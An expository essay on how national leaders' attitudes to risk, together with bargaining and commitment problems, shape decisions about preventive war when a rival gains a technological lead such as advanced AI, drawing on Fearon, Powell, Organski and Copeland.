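# Risk acceptance of national leaders facing a shifting technological balance

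## What it means for a leader to accept risk when power is shifting

Risk acceptance is a preference for a gamble over a sure outcome equal to the gamble's average value. Economists developed the idea to study choices about money, and scholars of international relations adopted it to describe how national leaders choose between war and peace. It matters most when the balance of power between two states is shifting. The leader of the declining state can act now or wait and face a stronger rival later, and both are risky. Growth in population, industry or armies can shift the balance, as can a new technology such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

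Suppose an intelligence chief tells a head of government that a rival will have far more capable AI within two years. The rival is the frontrunner, the state ahead in AI, and the leader's own state is the laggard, which expects to fall behind. The leader could accept falling behind and bargain for the best terms available, though a state that will be stronger later cannot easily commit now to honouring a deal (theorists call this the commitment problem). The leader could also sabotage the rival's data centres, which might delay its progress, or go to war while the odds are still tolerable. Will the laggard's leader gamble on force, and will the frontrunner's leader, who can guess at these options, press the advantage or hold back?

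Such a warning would probably concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The term is loose, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes each contributor's own definition. Karl Mueller, one of the contributors, reserves the term for systems that can also improve themselves, because that ability leads enthusiasts to expect explosive growth and transformed armed forces soon afterwards.

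The laggard's worst fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep doing so. Mueller lists capabilities that advocates think AGI might supply, which together would amount to such an advantage: weapons and cyber tools that nobody can defend against, a shield against even a large nuclear strike, runaway economic growth, and the means to manipulate an adversary's politics. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any of this would let one nuclear power control another. He argues that invading a state with well-configured nuclear forces would remain extremely difficult, and that such a state could answer threats with nuclear risks of its own. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed laggard faces decline rather than subjugation, and the case for desperate measures is much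 weaker. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a leader who doesn't know or trust Fearon's argument may still act as though subjugation were possible.

### Preventive war, preemptive attack and lesser steps

A preventive war is one a state starts because fighting now looks better than the expected result of facing a stronger rival later. A preemptive attack is one a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, describes preemption as striking first rather than second, and prevention as fighting sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption, and arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war in the century before the study. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003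 were preventive. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually rejects preventive ones.

A preemptor expects a war whatever happens and is choosing between two versions of it, whereas a preventer who waits has some chance of never facing the feared war. An AI race mostly presents the preventer's problem, since a rival that is training a powerful model is not necessarily about to attack. But prevention can feel as urgent as preemption. RAND notes that before the Osirak raid the threat was years away but the opportunity to remove it was closing, which created that urgency. A leader who thinks a rival's AI will soon be beyond the reach of sabotage would feel the same pressure to act quickly.

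Preventive action is any forcible step to halt or slow a rival's rise, from covert sabotage and cyberattack to war. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy limits the term "preventive war" to military responses to a shift in military power, and counts covert action among the alternatives. Mueller's "preventive attack" is deliberately broader and includes cyberattacks and assassinations. The broader category is more useful for AI, because a leader who would never order an invasion might well order the corruption of a rival's training data.

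### Three attitudes to a gamble

The standard tool for describing such choices is expected utility. Utility is a number for how strongly someone prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, with each weighted by its probability. Write X for a gamble, E[X] for its average value and U for a person's utility. Collins, in *expected utility theory*, gives the three possible attitudes as follows:

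- risk aversion: U(E[X]) > E[U(X)], so the person prefers the sure average to the gamble;
- risk neutrality: U(E[X]) = E[U(X)], so the person is indifferent;
- risk acceptance: U(E[X]) < E[U(X)], so the person prefers the gamble.

*Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (O'Neill, 1998) illustrates attitudes to risk with a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of $200 or nothing. The gamble is worth $100 on average, so a risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two. People's attitudes can be compared by their certainty equivalent, the sure outcome they find as good as a given gamble. A risk-averse person whose utility is the square root of the money would swap this gamble for a sure $50, while a risk-acceptant person whose utility is the square of the money would want about $141.

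Suppose the leader of a lagging state is in the same position. A scale from 0 to 100 measures the share of the disputed stakes that the state ends up with, minus any war damage. Accepting decline guarantees 40. War gives a 35 per cent chance of 100 and a 65 per cent chance of 0, so its average is 35.

Suppose decline leaves a leader with a certain payoff of 40, while war offers a 35 per cent chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. A risk-neutral leader compares 40 with war's expected payoff of 35 and accepts decline. A risk-averse leader with square-root utility also accepts decline, which gives a utility of about 6.3, compared with 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 from war. A risk-acceptant leader with squared utility goes to war, because decline gives 1,600 and war gives 0.35 × 10,000 = 3,500. The risk-acceptant leader would fight if the chance of victory were above 16 per cent, the risk-neutral leader if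 it were above 40 per cent, and the risk-averse leader if it were above about 63 per cent.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thinks very few leaders are risk-acceptant. He likens such a leader to a compulsive gambler who accepts a series of bets that he can expect to end in the elimination of his state and regime, and he offers Hitler as a possible exception to the rule that leaders don't behave this way. The arithmetic supports him, since a state with about a one-in-three chance of winning each of three wars would win all three only about 4 per cent of the time. But his argument works best against a leader who is risk-acceptant about everything. O'Neill points out that the same person can be risk-averse at one level of wealth and risk-seeking at another, and psychologists have argued that attitudes to risk depend heavily on the reference point, the outcome against which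 someone measures gains and losses. A leader might therefore take one such gamble when things look bad and never take another.

### What people mistake for a taste for risk

Starting a war does not show that a leader is risk-acceptant. Of the three leaders in this example, only the risk-acceptant one fights, but the risk-neutral leader would also fight if other parts of the example changed slightly.

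A leader may choose war because of beliefs about the odds rather than a taste for risk. Suppose victory is worth 100, defeat 0 and decline 40. If the leader's generals put the chance of victory at 45 per cent, war is worth 45 on average, and a risk-neutral leader will fight. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* ties the strength of the preventive motive to leaders' expectations about how fast their state will decline, how far behind it will fall, how likely a later war is, and their chances of winning. O'Neill also separates risk aversion from ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unclear probabilities. A person can be ambiguity-averse and still enjoy a gamble whose odds are known. This distinction matters for AI because nobody can give the leader a trustworthy estimate of the odds.

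The size of the stakes has a similar effect. If the odds stay at 35 per cent but decline would leave 30 instead of 40, the risk-neutral leader fights again. Fearon builds this into his model by measuring the costs of war relative to the possible benefits, so the same expected casualties count for less in a struggle for survival than in a minor dispute. A leader who believes that AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage, and that a rival's AGI therefore means subjugation, has in effect scored decline at 0. At that score, all three leaders fight on any chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

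Resolve is harder to separate from risk acceptance, because attitude to risk is part of it. NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, describes resolve as the ability to stand firm while others back down. In his account, it depends both on the situation (the harm expected from fighting and from backing down, including damage to reputation) and on the actor's traits, including patience, self-control, concern for honour and attitude to risk. *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017) tests part of this idea in experiments on public opinion about military interventions, and uses differences in attitudes to time and risk to help explain why some people persist when others want to leave. Resolve and risk acceptance are therefore related, but a very cautious leader can still refuse to back down if retreat would bring down the government,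 and a leader who readily accepts risk can give way quickly when little is at stake.

A leader who misjudges the odds can also appear to accept risk. Suppose a risk-neutral leader believes the chance of victory is 45 per cent when it is really 10. The leader fights, very probably loses, and is remembered as reckless. Fearon traces such mistakes to several sources, including nationalist feeling, the difficulty of predicting how new technologies will perform in battle, and information that the other side withholds. O'Neill complains that scholars who apply theories of risk to history tend to pick decisions that leaders later regretted. He remarks that one might find a study of Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs, but not of his blockade during the Cuban missile crisis. Choosing cases this way relies on hindsight when it should rely on a calculation of the odds.

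There is a deeper difficulty, and it affects the 0-to-100 scale itself. O'Neill's main objection is that the economists' definition makes sense only where equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of something, as they do with dollars. War and peace rarely offer such a scale. If an analyst scored decline at 30 instead of 40, to describe exactly the same situation, the leader who refused to fight would no longer look risk-neutral but risk-averse. (This differs from the change in stakes above. There the world got worse for the leader, and here only the numbering changes.)

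O'Neill's first remedy is to compare leaders with one another. One leader is more risk-acceptant than another if, for matching outcomes, the first leader's utilities form a convex (upward-bending) curve when plotted against the second's. By this test, the squared-utility leader is more risk-acceptant than the square-root leader, whatever numbers we assign to the outcomes. Claims that one leader accepts more risk than another are therefore easier to defend than claims that a leader is risk-acceptant in absolute terms.

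### When waiting is the wider gamble

Preventive war and waiting are both gambles, though the discussion so far has treated waiting as the safe choice, as many people do. Levy cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it most unlike politicians to gamble everything now for a speculative gain in the distant future. Levy accepts that preventive war is a gamble and replies, "But so is inaction". A leader who waits does not know how far the state will fall, what the rival will want once it is stronger, whether allies will help, or whether a war will come anyway.

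In a second example, waiting is the gamble. If the leader waits, there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival uses its lead mildly, which leaves the leader with 64, and a 30 per cent chance that it takes everything, which leaves 0. Sabotage now would slow the rival but cause a lasting quarrel, leaving the leader with 36 for certain. The risk-neutral leader waits, because waiting has an expected value of 44.8. The risk-averse leader chooses sabotage, because it yields a utility of 6, while waiting yields 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The risk-acceptant leader, who went to war in the first example, waits.

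| Leader | Certainty equivalent of war (decline is worth 40) | Choice | Certainty equivalent of waiting (sabotage is worth 36) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 12.3 | accepts decline | 31.4 | sabotages |
| Risk-neutral | 35 | accepts decline | 44.8 | waits |
| Risk-acceptant | 59.2 | fights | 53.5 | waits |

The claim that risk-acceptant leaders fight holds only when fighting has a wider range of possible outcomes than waiting. If waiting has the wider range, fear of the worst case pushes a risk-averse leader towards force. Bismarck described the same choice in a jibe quoted by Levy, that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death", because it accepts a certain loss now to escape an uncertain one later. An observer who knows that a leader is cautious can therefore predict rather little about what that leader will do in an AI race without also knowing which course the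 leader considers safe.

The second example makes the generous assumption that sabotage has a certain result. Real sabotage can fail, the rival can rebuild, or retaliation can grow into the war that everyone wanted to avoid. The risk-averse leader also prefers sabotage only slightly, and would wait like the others if it carried more than a one-in-fifteen chance of ending at 0. A full-scale attack on a nuclear power could hardly be that safe. But a leader might believe that a deniable cyberattack is, since Kreps and colleagues observe that many possible attacks on AI development could remain covert.

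## Why a power shift can cause war even among leaders with no taste for risk

So far, the declining state's leader has chosen between options with fixed terms. But the rising state can change those terms by offering concessions to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. Why would two leaders who dislike gambling and agree about the odds ever go to war? Fearon (1995) gave the standard answer, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) made it more general.

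### The bargain that ought to exist

Fearon starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Whatever division a war produces, the two sides could have agreed on it beforehand and kept the lives and money they lost by fighting. In his example, two players are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Risk aversion widens this range of deals, because a cautious leader will accept a smaller share to avoid the gamble.

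The result rests on three assumptions: there is a true probability that each side would win, the sides can divide the stake (or compensate each other for it), and the leaders are risk-neutral or risk-averse. Powell shows that the last two are stronger than necessary. For example, if two leaders have the squared utility of the earlier risk-acceptant leader and an even chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the stake, each finds war as good as getting 64 per cent of the stake for certain. No split can give both of them 64 per cent, but they could toss a coin for the whole stake. Both prefer the toss to war because it offers the same odds without the destruction.

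But the loser of the toss still has an army and may refuse to honor the result. Powell compares the problem to binding arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. Risk acceptance by itself therefore doesn't rule out a deal, though it may leave only deals that depend on someone keeping a promise.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders miss such deals. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Powell thinks private information explains some wars poorly. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, the British government became more certain of what he wanted and less willing to let him have it. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, learning more should have made a deal easier. Fearon's second reason is the commitment problem,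 which can cause war even when nobody is hiding anything.

### How a fast shift removes the bargain

Suppose the thing in dispute yields 1 a year for ever, and both sides count each year's benefits at 0.9 of the previous year's. The whole stream of benefits is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 20 per cent from next year on. The winner takes the whole stream, and c is the damage the war does to the declining state, measured on the same scale. Both leaders are risk-neutral and know all these numbers.

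War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − c, or 6 − c, to the declining state. Next year, fighting would be worth only 2 − c to it, so the rising state would need to offer terms worth only that much, and nothing once c reaches 2. This year, the rising state can offer at most the whole stake, which is worth 1. The best credible peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × (2 − c), or 1 when c is above 2.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of war now | Value of the best credible peace | Choice |
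|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.9 | war |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | war |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | war |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | indifferent |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | peace |

War wins until its cost reaches 5, which is half of everything at stake.

Both states would prefer some deals to war. If war costs 1, the declining state would accept slightly more than half the stake every year. The rising state would then get slightly less than 5 in total, which is more than the 4 minus its own costs that it would get if attacked now. But next year the rising state could cut the declining state's share to a tenth, and the declining state would have to accept. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a political scientist's post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a costly war but know that it would be worthless once the rising state dominates.

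Fearon's own formula needs a correction here. He writes that the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where c is the cost of war, δ is the discount factor (0.9 here), and p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift. These numbers give 0.32 > 0.01c, so war would be rational at any cost below 32, more than three times the value of everything in dispute. The formula is wrong because it allows the rising state to demand more than the whole stake (four times as much, at a cost of 32), which is more than the declining state has to give. With that limit included, war is rational only at costs below 5. Fearon's argument still holds, but the printed formula greatly overstates how costly a preventive war can be and still be rational.

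The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the same fall from 60 to 20 per cent takes eight years, at 5 points a year. The declining state then attacks only if war costs less than 0.5, and if it doesn't attack in the first year, it never will. Each year's loss is small enough for that year's concessions to cover.

Powell turns this into a general rule: bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save. In symbols, war follows when

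δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)],

where B is the value of everything to be divided, and M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states can secure by fighting. His version differs from Fearon's in two ways. War destroys a fraction d of the stake, and the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever peace saves. With the odds used above, the left side is 3.2(1 − d) and the right side is 10d, so war breaks out only if it would destroy less than about 24 per cent of the stake. The cutoff of one half is therefore specific to a rising state that drives the hardest possible bargain.

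The same rule covers preemption, because a state that negotiates when it could strike gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which is also a sudden shift in power. Powell finds a similar problem inside governments. Suppose the faction in power has a 50 per cent chance of keeping office if it settles a dispute and a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins, while the faction out of power always gets a fifth of the state's resources. If the state has a 60 per cent chance of victory and war would destroy less than about 22 per cent of the stake, the ruling faction will reject every deal the other state would offer. Its domestic rivals would promise it a bigger share in return for peace, but they couldn't be held to that promise after taking office. An outsider might mistake a risk-neutral leader's worry about losing office for a love of risk.

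In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack, which is the usual explanation. He cites the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over a country that relied on oil. The argument holds even if the rival is neither wicked nor unpredictable, because the rising state's incentive to ask for more comes from its new strength, which everyone can foresee.

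Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory explains the start of wars better than their end. If states fight because the rival cannot be trusted once it is strong, only destroying it solves the problem, yet most wars end in some kind of settlement. War is also much less worthwhile if the rival can recover from defeat. Suppose victory holds the rival down for only three years, after which the odds fall to 20 per cent anyway, while defeat still means losing everything. War is then worth fighting only if it costs less than about 0.6, compared with a cutoff of 5 before. The case for bombing a rival's laboratories therefore depends on how long they would take to rebuild.

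### What this implies for nuclear powers

A war between nuclear powers could easily do each of them damage worth more than half of what they are disputing. When the damage would be that great, the declining state keeps the peace even if it expects one good year and nothing afterwards. Two leaders who are sure a war would go nuclear should therefore not fight over a shift in power, however fast.

But leaders are rarely sure how much a war would cost. Suppose a limited war would cost the declining state 2 and a nuclear exchange would cost it 50, five times the value of the stake. The expected cost stays below the cutoff of 5 as long as the leader puts the chance of a nuclear exchange below one in sixteen. An optimistic general staff could persuade a leader that the chance is that low. The cutoff itself can also change. It assumes that losing everything in dispute scores 0, but a leader may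 believe that life under the rival would be worse than that. Suppose the leader scores that life at −4, whether it follows a lost war or a peaceful surrender. War now is then worth 4.4 − c and peace is worth −2.6, so the cutoff rises from 5 to 7.

Nuclear weapons may also stop the shift from mattering so much in the first place. Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own: if it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to attack now. A conventional army that will probably lose cannot make that threat believable. A nuclear force that can survive an attack comes closer, because the rising state cannot rule out that a desperate opponent will use it. (Fearon's 2025 essay on AGI applies similar reasoning to a nuclear-armed laggard.)

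Powell also describes how an expensive peace can lead to war without any shift in power. If deterring a rival costs a tenth of the stake every year, it costs 1 over the whole stream. A state whose chance of winning matches its present share would then prefer war if the war cost less than 1 and victory ended the need for deterrence. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that if the burden of deterrence threatened to end in war or dictatorship, the government would have to consider whether its duty was to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". The United States kept paying for deterrence instead.

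### Adding attitudes to risk

In the worked example, the declining leader's attitude to risk makes no difference. War ends in the whole stake or nothing, the best peace offers the whole stake this year, and next year's terms are worth as much as another all-or-nothing war. A leader with square-root utility and a leader with squared utility both assign a utility of 1 to the whole stake and 0 to nothing, so they reach the same totals, as long as c measures the cost in each leader's own utility. The theory is stronger for explaining war without appealing to anyone's temperament, but it is also limited, because many wars end between total victory and total defeat.

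Woosang Kim and James Morrow allowed for those middling results in a model published in 1992, in which the likely outcome of a war shifts steadily in the rising state's favour. At any moment the rising state may issue a challenge, and war follows only if the declining state resists. If the declining state accepts the challenge instead, it faces ever larger demands, because here too the rising state cannot promise to stop.

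A rising state is more willing to fight if its leader is risk-acceptant. War now is a gamble, whereas a rising state that waits keeps what it has and can expect concessions later. A rising state is also more willing to fight if it dislikes the status quo, if war would do it little harm, and if its power is growing slowly, because then it gains less by waiting. Kim and Morrow could not prove all of this algebraically and relied partly on calculations over plausible values. They report that the results can fail when the status quo already suits the rising state well or gives it less than about a fifth of what is in dispute.

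For the declining state, they conclude the opposite, that caution makes it resist for longer, because it has no safe option. If it gives in now, its later settlements will match the results of wars fought at worsening odds, and a risk-averse leader may prefer to fight while disaster is less likely. The rising state risks more by fighting, but the declining state may risk more by waiting, as discussed earlier, so the same aversion to risk can push the two in different directions.

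The finding about the declining state, however, depends on the formula used for that state's utility. *War and Power*, a set of mathematics lecture notes, reworks the model with a different and equally reasonable formula. Time in the model runs from −1 to 1, with equal power at 0. Suppose the cost of war is a twentieth of the rate at which power shifts. Under Kim and Morrow's formula, a declining state that is risk-neutral or moderately risk-averse resists challenges until about 0.23, while a risk-acceptant one gives up at about 0.13. The alternative formula reverses the effect, so that the risk-neutral and risk-acceptant states resist until 0.23 and the risk-averse one gives up at 0.13. According to the notes, there is no obvious way to choose between the formulas. The model is therefore not a sound basis for predicting how a cautious leader of a declining state will behave.

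The model also fits preventive attacks less well than crises in which a rising state makes a demand and a declining state must answer it. A preventive attacker doesn't wait for a demand, and its victim cannot decline to take part, so the rising leader's temperament probably matters less in these attacks than Kim and Morrow's results suggest.

Kim and Morrow do agree with Fearon that wars over shifting power become more likely as their expected cost falls. They infer that such shifts cannot directly cause the greatest wars, because no state starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody. Shifts in power start small wars, which other states then join, as they did after Austria declared war on Serbia in 1914. For nuclear powers, the main danger is therefore a war that both sides expect to be small.

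### When nobody is sure that the shift will come

The declining state in the example knows that its odds will collapse next year, but real leaders have to guess whether a rival's weapons programme exists and whether it will work. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model the spread of a new military technology that could shift the balance of power. When one side already has the technology, they find that war is more likely if the other side is likely to acquire it and the resulting shift would be large and lasting. When neither side has it, war is more likely if the expected shift favours one side, for instance because that side has a better chance of acquiring the technology. A race to AGI between a frontrunner and a laggard looks more like this second situation.

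In the example, the decision to attack depends heavily on how likely the rival's programme is to succeed. If the programme fails, the declining state's chance of winning stays at 60 per cent. If war costs 1, the declining state attacks when it puts the programme's chance of success above about 14 per cent. If war costs 4, that threshold rises to about 44 per cent. A lead that the other side will soon match does less lasting harm to the state that is behind, but it also gives its holder a reason to use it before the other side catches up.

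Bas and Coe assume that the technology arrives with some probability. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro instead let the rival choose whether to arm. They argue that most shifts large and rapid enough to threaten war come from such choices rather than from economic growth. If everyone could see the choice, there would be no war, because the threat of a preventive attack would deter the rival from arming. If the rival can hide its programme, it may be tempted to finish in secret and reveal the programme only once it is complete. Its adversary knows this and may attack on suspicion, sometimes when the rival is not arming. They use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their case.

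A leader who attacks at the 14 per cent cutoff, with a well-founded estimate of the chance that a programme exists and would succeed, will be wrong about six times in seven but will still have acted rationally by the model's standards. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against innocent states. In the example, lower expected losses from war have the same effect, because a leader then needs less evidence to justify attacking.

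Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to AI and points to a similar gap in what rivals can see. Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre, but outsiders find it much harder to tell which algorithms it runs or how capable the newest unreleased models are. Delaney thinks a country that alone develops artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10 per cent, largely because a rival's nuclear forces are so hard to disable. If the fall to 20 per cent in the example represents such an advantage and war costs 1, an attack is worthwhile on Delaney's estimate but not on the reader's. Another reader expected governments to see AI as a useful commercial product whose military uses spread gradually,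 much as those of computers did. A shift that nobody notices will not provoke a preventive war, though it might still leave the country that falls behind with worse terms.

### Could the rising state trade away its advantage?

One objection is that if growing strength invites attack, the rising state could slow its growth or hand some of that strength to its rival.

Fearon accepts that the rising state may have good reason to limit its growth in power. In the example, with war costing 1, the declining state would stay at peace if its chance of winning fell only to about 54 per cent and then stayed there. The rising state would have to give up most of its expected gain, but it would still end up with about 5 out of 10. If the declining state attacked now, the rising state would get only 4 minus its costs. Fearon notes that European states once did something like this under the name of "compensation",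 when a state that gained territory allowed others to make matching gains.

States can even bargain over the sources of power without ever fighting. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, each piece of territory that a state gives up makes its opponent a little stronger and leads to another demand. If every concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the state gives way bit by bit rather than fight. War occurs only if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would shift the military balance sharply. Powell calculates that for patient states, if war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the shift in the odds must be at least 25 percentage points. Finland may have faced a demand for such a concession in 1939, when it refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more.

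The objection is therefore strongest when states can divide the source of power into small pieces, check who holds it, and make the transfer hard to reverse. AI meets these conditions only in part. A frontrunner could sell chips to the laggard or limit its own data centres, and the laggard could count those data centres. The laggard would find it harder to check for better algorithms, and if a single breakthrough accounted for most of the shift in power, small transfers of hardware beforehand would not make that shift gradual. A promise to use the lead with restraint would be even less reliable, because it would have to hold after the laggard had lost the power to enforce it.

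Slowing down also has a drawback that the simple example leaves out. In Kim and Morrow's model, a rising state is more willing to fight when its power grows slowly, because it gains less by waiting. A slower shift also makes the declining state give in sooner, so the net effect on the risk of war is unclear. A frontrunner that agreed to slow its AI programme might calm the laggard but also have less reason to wait itself.

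## Whether rising challengers or declining powers start the war

In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks, because the rising state only has to wait. In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power-transition theory, arguing instead that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state nears or passes the dominant one, and that the rising state usually starts it. Anyone worried about a war over AI would therefore watch the state that is catching up if Organski is right, or the state that is losing ground if Fearon is.

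### The challenger as attacker

Organski pictured the world's states as a pyramid. The dominant state at the top has arranged trade, territory and diplomacy to suit itself, and most other strong states go along because they benefit too. But states industrialise at different times, so a latecomer with a large population can catch up with the dominant state through domestic growth alone.

In power-transition theory, the dangerous period is parity, which later researchers usually define as the time when the challenger has between about 80 and 120 per cent of the dominant state's power. Parity is not dangerous if the challenger is satisfied with the existing order, which is how the theory's proponents explain why the United States overtook Britain without a war. Organski also thought a fast overtaking was more dangerous than a slow one, because it gives neither side time to adjust.

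Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They examined pairs of leading powers over successive periods of about twenty years, starting in the 1860s, and counted the periods in which the two fought a major war.

| Relation between the two powers | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

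War occurred only where one power was overtaking the other, and in only five of those ten cases. If all twenty cases were independent, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But Organski and Kugler studied only four wars, so at least one must appear in the table twice, which means the cases weren't independent. Ten overtakings are also too few to estimate the rate of war precisely, since war in five of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

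The table also does not show who attacks, and the theory has a serious problem on this point. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a state has no logical reason to attack while it is still rising, because by waiting it can get what it wants more easily and with smaller losses. He adds that this holds even for a state that wants status rather than security, because a quick victory with small losses also brings more status.

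The disputed stake used earlier, worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9 a year, shows how much the objection matters. If a rising state has an even chance of winning it now and an 80 per cent chance in five years, war now is worth 5. War in five years will be worth 8 then, or about 4.7 today. A risk-neutral leader who gets nothing from the existing order would attack now. But if the existing order gives the state even 7 per cent of the stake each year, waiting is better, and counting the costs of war strengthens the case further.

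The example also goes against Organski's view of speed. If the rising state needs only four years to reach 80 per cent, a later war is worth about 5.2 today, and even the leader who gets nothing in the meantime will wait. Kim and Morrow's result on slow growth supports the same conclusion.

The leader's attitude to risk matters when waiting brings concessions instead of a later war. Suppose the rising state gets nothing for five years and then receives 80 per cent of the stake without fighting. A leader with square-root utility values that prospect at about 5.3 today and waits. The risk-neutral leader values it at 4.7 and the squared-utility leader at 3.8, so both would rather fight now. Power-transition theory therefore needs a challenger who is impatient and gets very little from the existing order, or who has some taste for gambling, although its usual statement in terms of parity and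 dissatisfaction doesn't mention temperament. (A rising state might also strike early because it expects an attack, but then the other side's fear of decline is what causes the war.)

### The declining power as attacker

Copeland's dynamic differentials theory is based on a state's current military power relative to others and how the state expects that balance to change. He assumes that states are rational, want security above all, and cannot be sure of others' future intentions. Under those conditions, he argues, a dominant but declining military power is the state most likely to start a major war.

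How strong the declining state must be depends on the number of great powers. In a multipolar system, with several great powers, an attacker may face a coalition, so Copeland expects a major war only if the declining state has a significant military lead. In a bipolar system, with two, no third power is large enough to tip the balance, so a declining state can attack when it is only roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes when it is weaker. Copeland points out that Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs all went to war when the two sides were about equal.

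Copeland also separates military power from economic power and from potential power, meaning resources such as population, raw materials and technology that a state could later turn into wealth and arms. These distinctions explain why a government with the strongest army in Europe might still be frightened. If a rival has far more people and land and is just starting to industrialise, the militarily stronger state may see its own decline as both deep and inevitable. He thinks those two beliefs make war much more likely.

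Suppose a declining state has a 70 per cent chance of surviving if it strikes now. If it waits, it is in danger only if the rival overtakes it, attacks it and wins. If the rival is certain to overtake it and the state would have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack, striking now is safer whenever the chance that the rival attacks after overtaking it is above one in three. If the rival has only a 50 per cent chance of overtaking it, that threshold rises to two in three. If the rival is certain to overtake it but the decline is shallower, so that the state would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the threshold is 60 per cent.

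As in the earlier example of all-or-nothing war, the three types of leader would all make the same choice here, because the options differ only in the chance of survival. Copeland can therefore explain major war without referring to leaders' attitudes to risk. But this explanation works only if it leaves out the outcome most declining powers get, which is survival with less influence. Once a leader ranks that outcome between safety and destruction, attitude to risk affects the choice again and can favour either war or waiting.

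Declining states also have choices short of war. adambrown.info's reading notes, *Copeland The Origins of Major War*, list five options for a declining state: reassurance, doing nothing, deterrence, starting a crisis and starting a war. The choice depends partly on whether a hard-line policy could reverse the decline, how much it would raise the risk of an unintended war, and how likely the rival is to attack later. A leader who thinks war is too dangerous and passivity nearly as bad may choose to start a crisis. Copeland argues that the state that foresaw its own decline started each dangerous crisis of the early Cold War.

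When one state is overtaking another, Organski expects the rising state to attack, while Copeland expects the declining state to do so. By Copeland's count, the declining great power brought on all seven pre-1900 major wars he examines, and German leaders started both world wars only after they saw that Germany was declining. The First World War is the best test because it is claimed as evidence for both theories.

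### Germany in 1914

Organski treated Germany as the challenger and Britain as the dominant state, but the timing fits his theory badly. Copeland quotes Organski and Kugler's own finding that Germany had clearly surpassed Britain by 1913, and their admission that the world wars came after the challenger had passed the dominant state, contrary to their model. They defended the theory by comparing alliances instead of single states, since Germany's coalition had not yet overtaken Britain's. Woosang Kim also found a link between near-equal power and major war only when he included allies.

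Copeland replies that these adjustments concede the main point. Kugler and William Domke estimated that Germany in 1914 was almost as powerful militarily as Britain, Russia and France combined. By that estimate, Germany was already the strongest power in Europe, which raises the question of why it would risk that position.

Copeland argues that Germany feared being overtaken by Russia. The Russian government had approved a large expansion of its army, due for completion in 1917, and was using French loans to build railways that would bring troops to the German border faster. In the spring of 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would be too strong in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. In July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his aide Kurt Riezler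 that Russia was growing into an ever heavier nightmare. Jagow wrote his account of the conversation with Moltke after the war, and historians dispute whether Riezler later reworked the diary in which he recorded Bethmann Hollweg's remark. Still, both sources show men who were afraid of being overtaken by Russia rather than eager to overtake Britain, which Bethmann Hollweg spent the end of July trying to keep out of the war.

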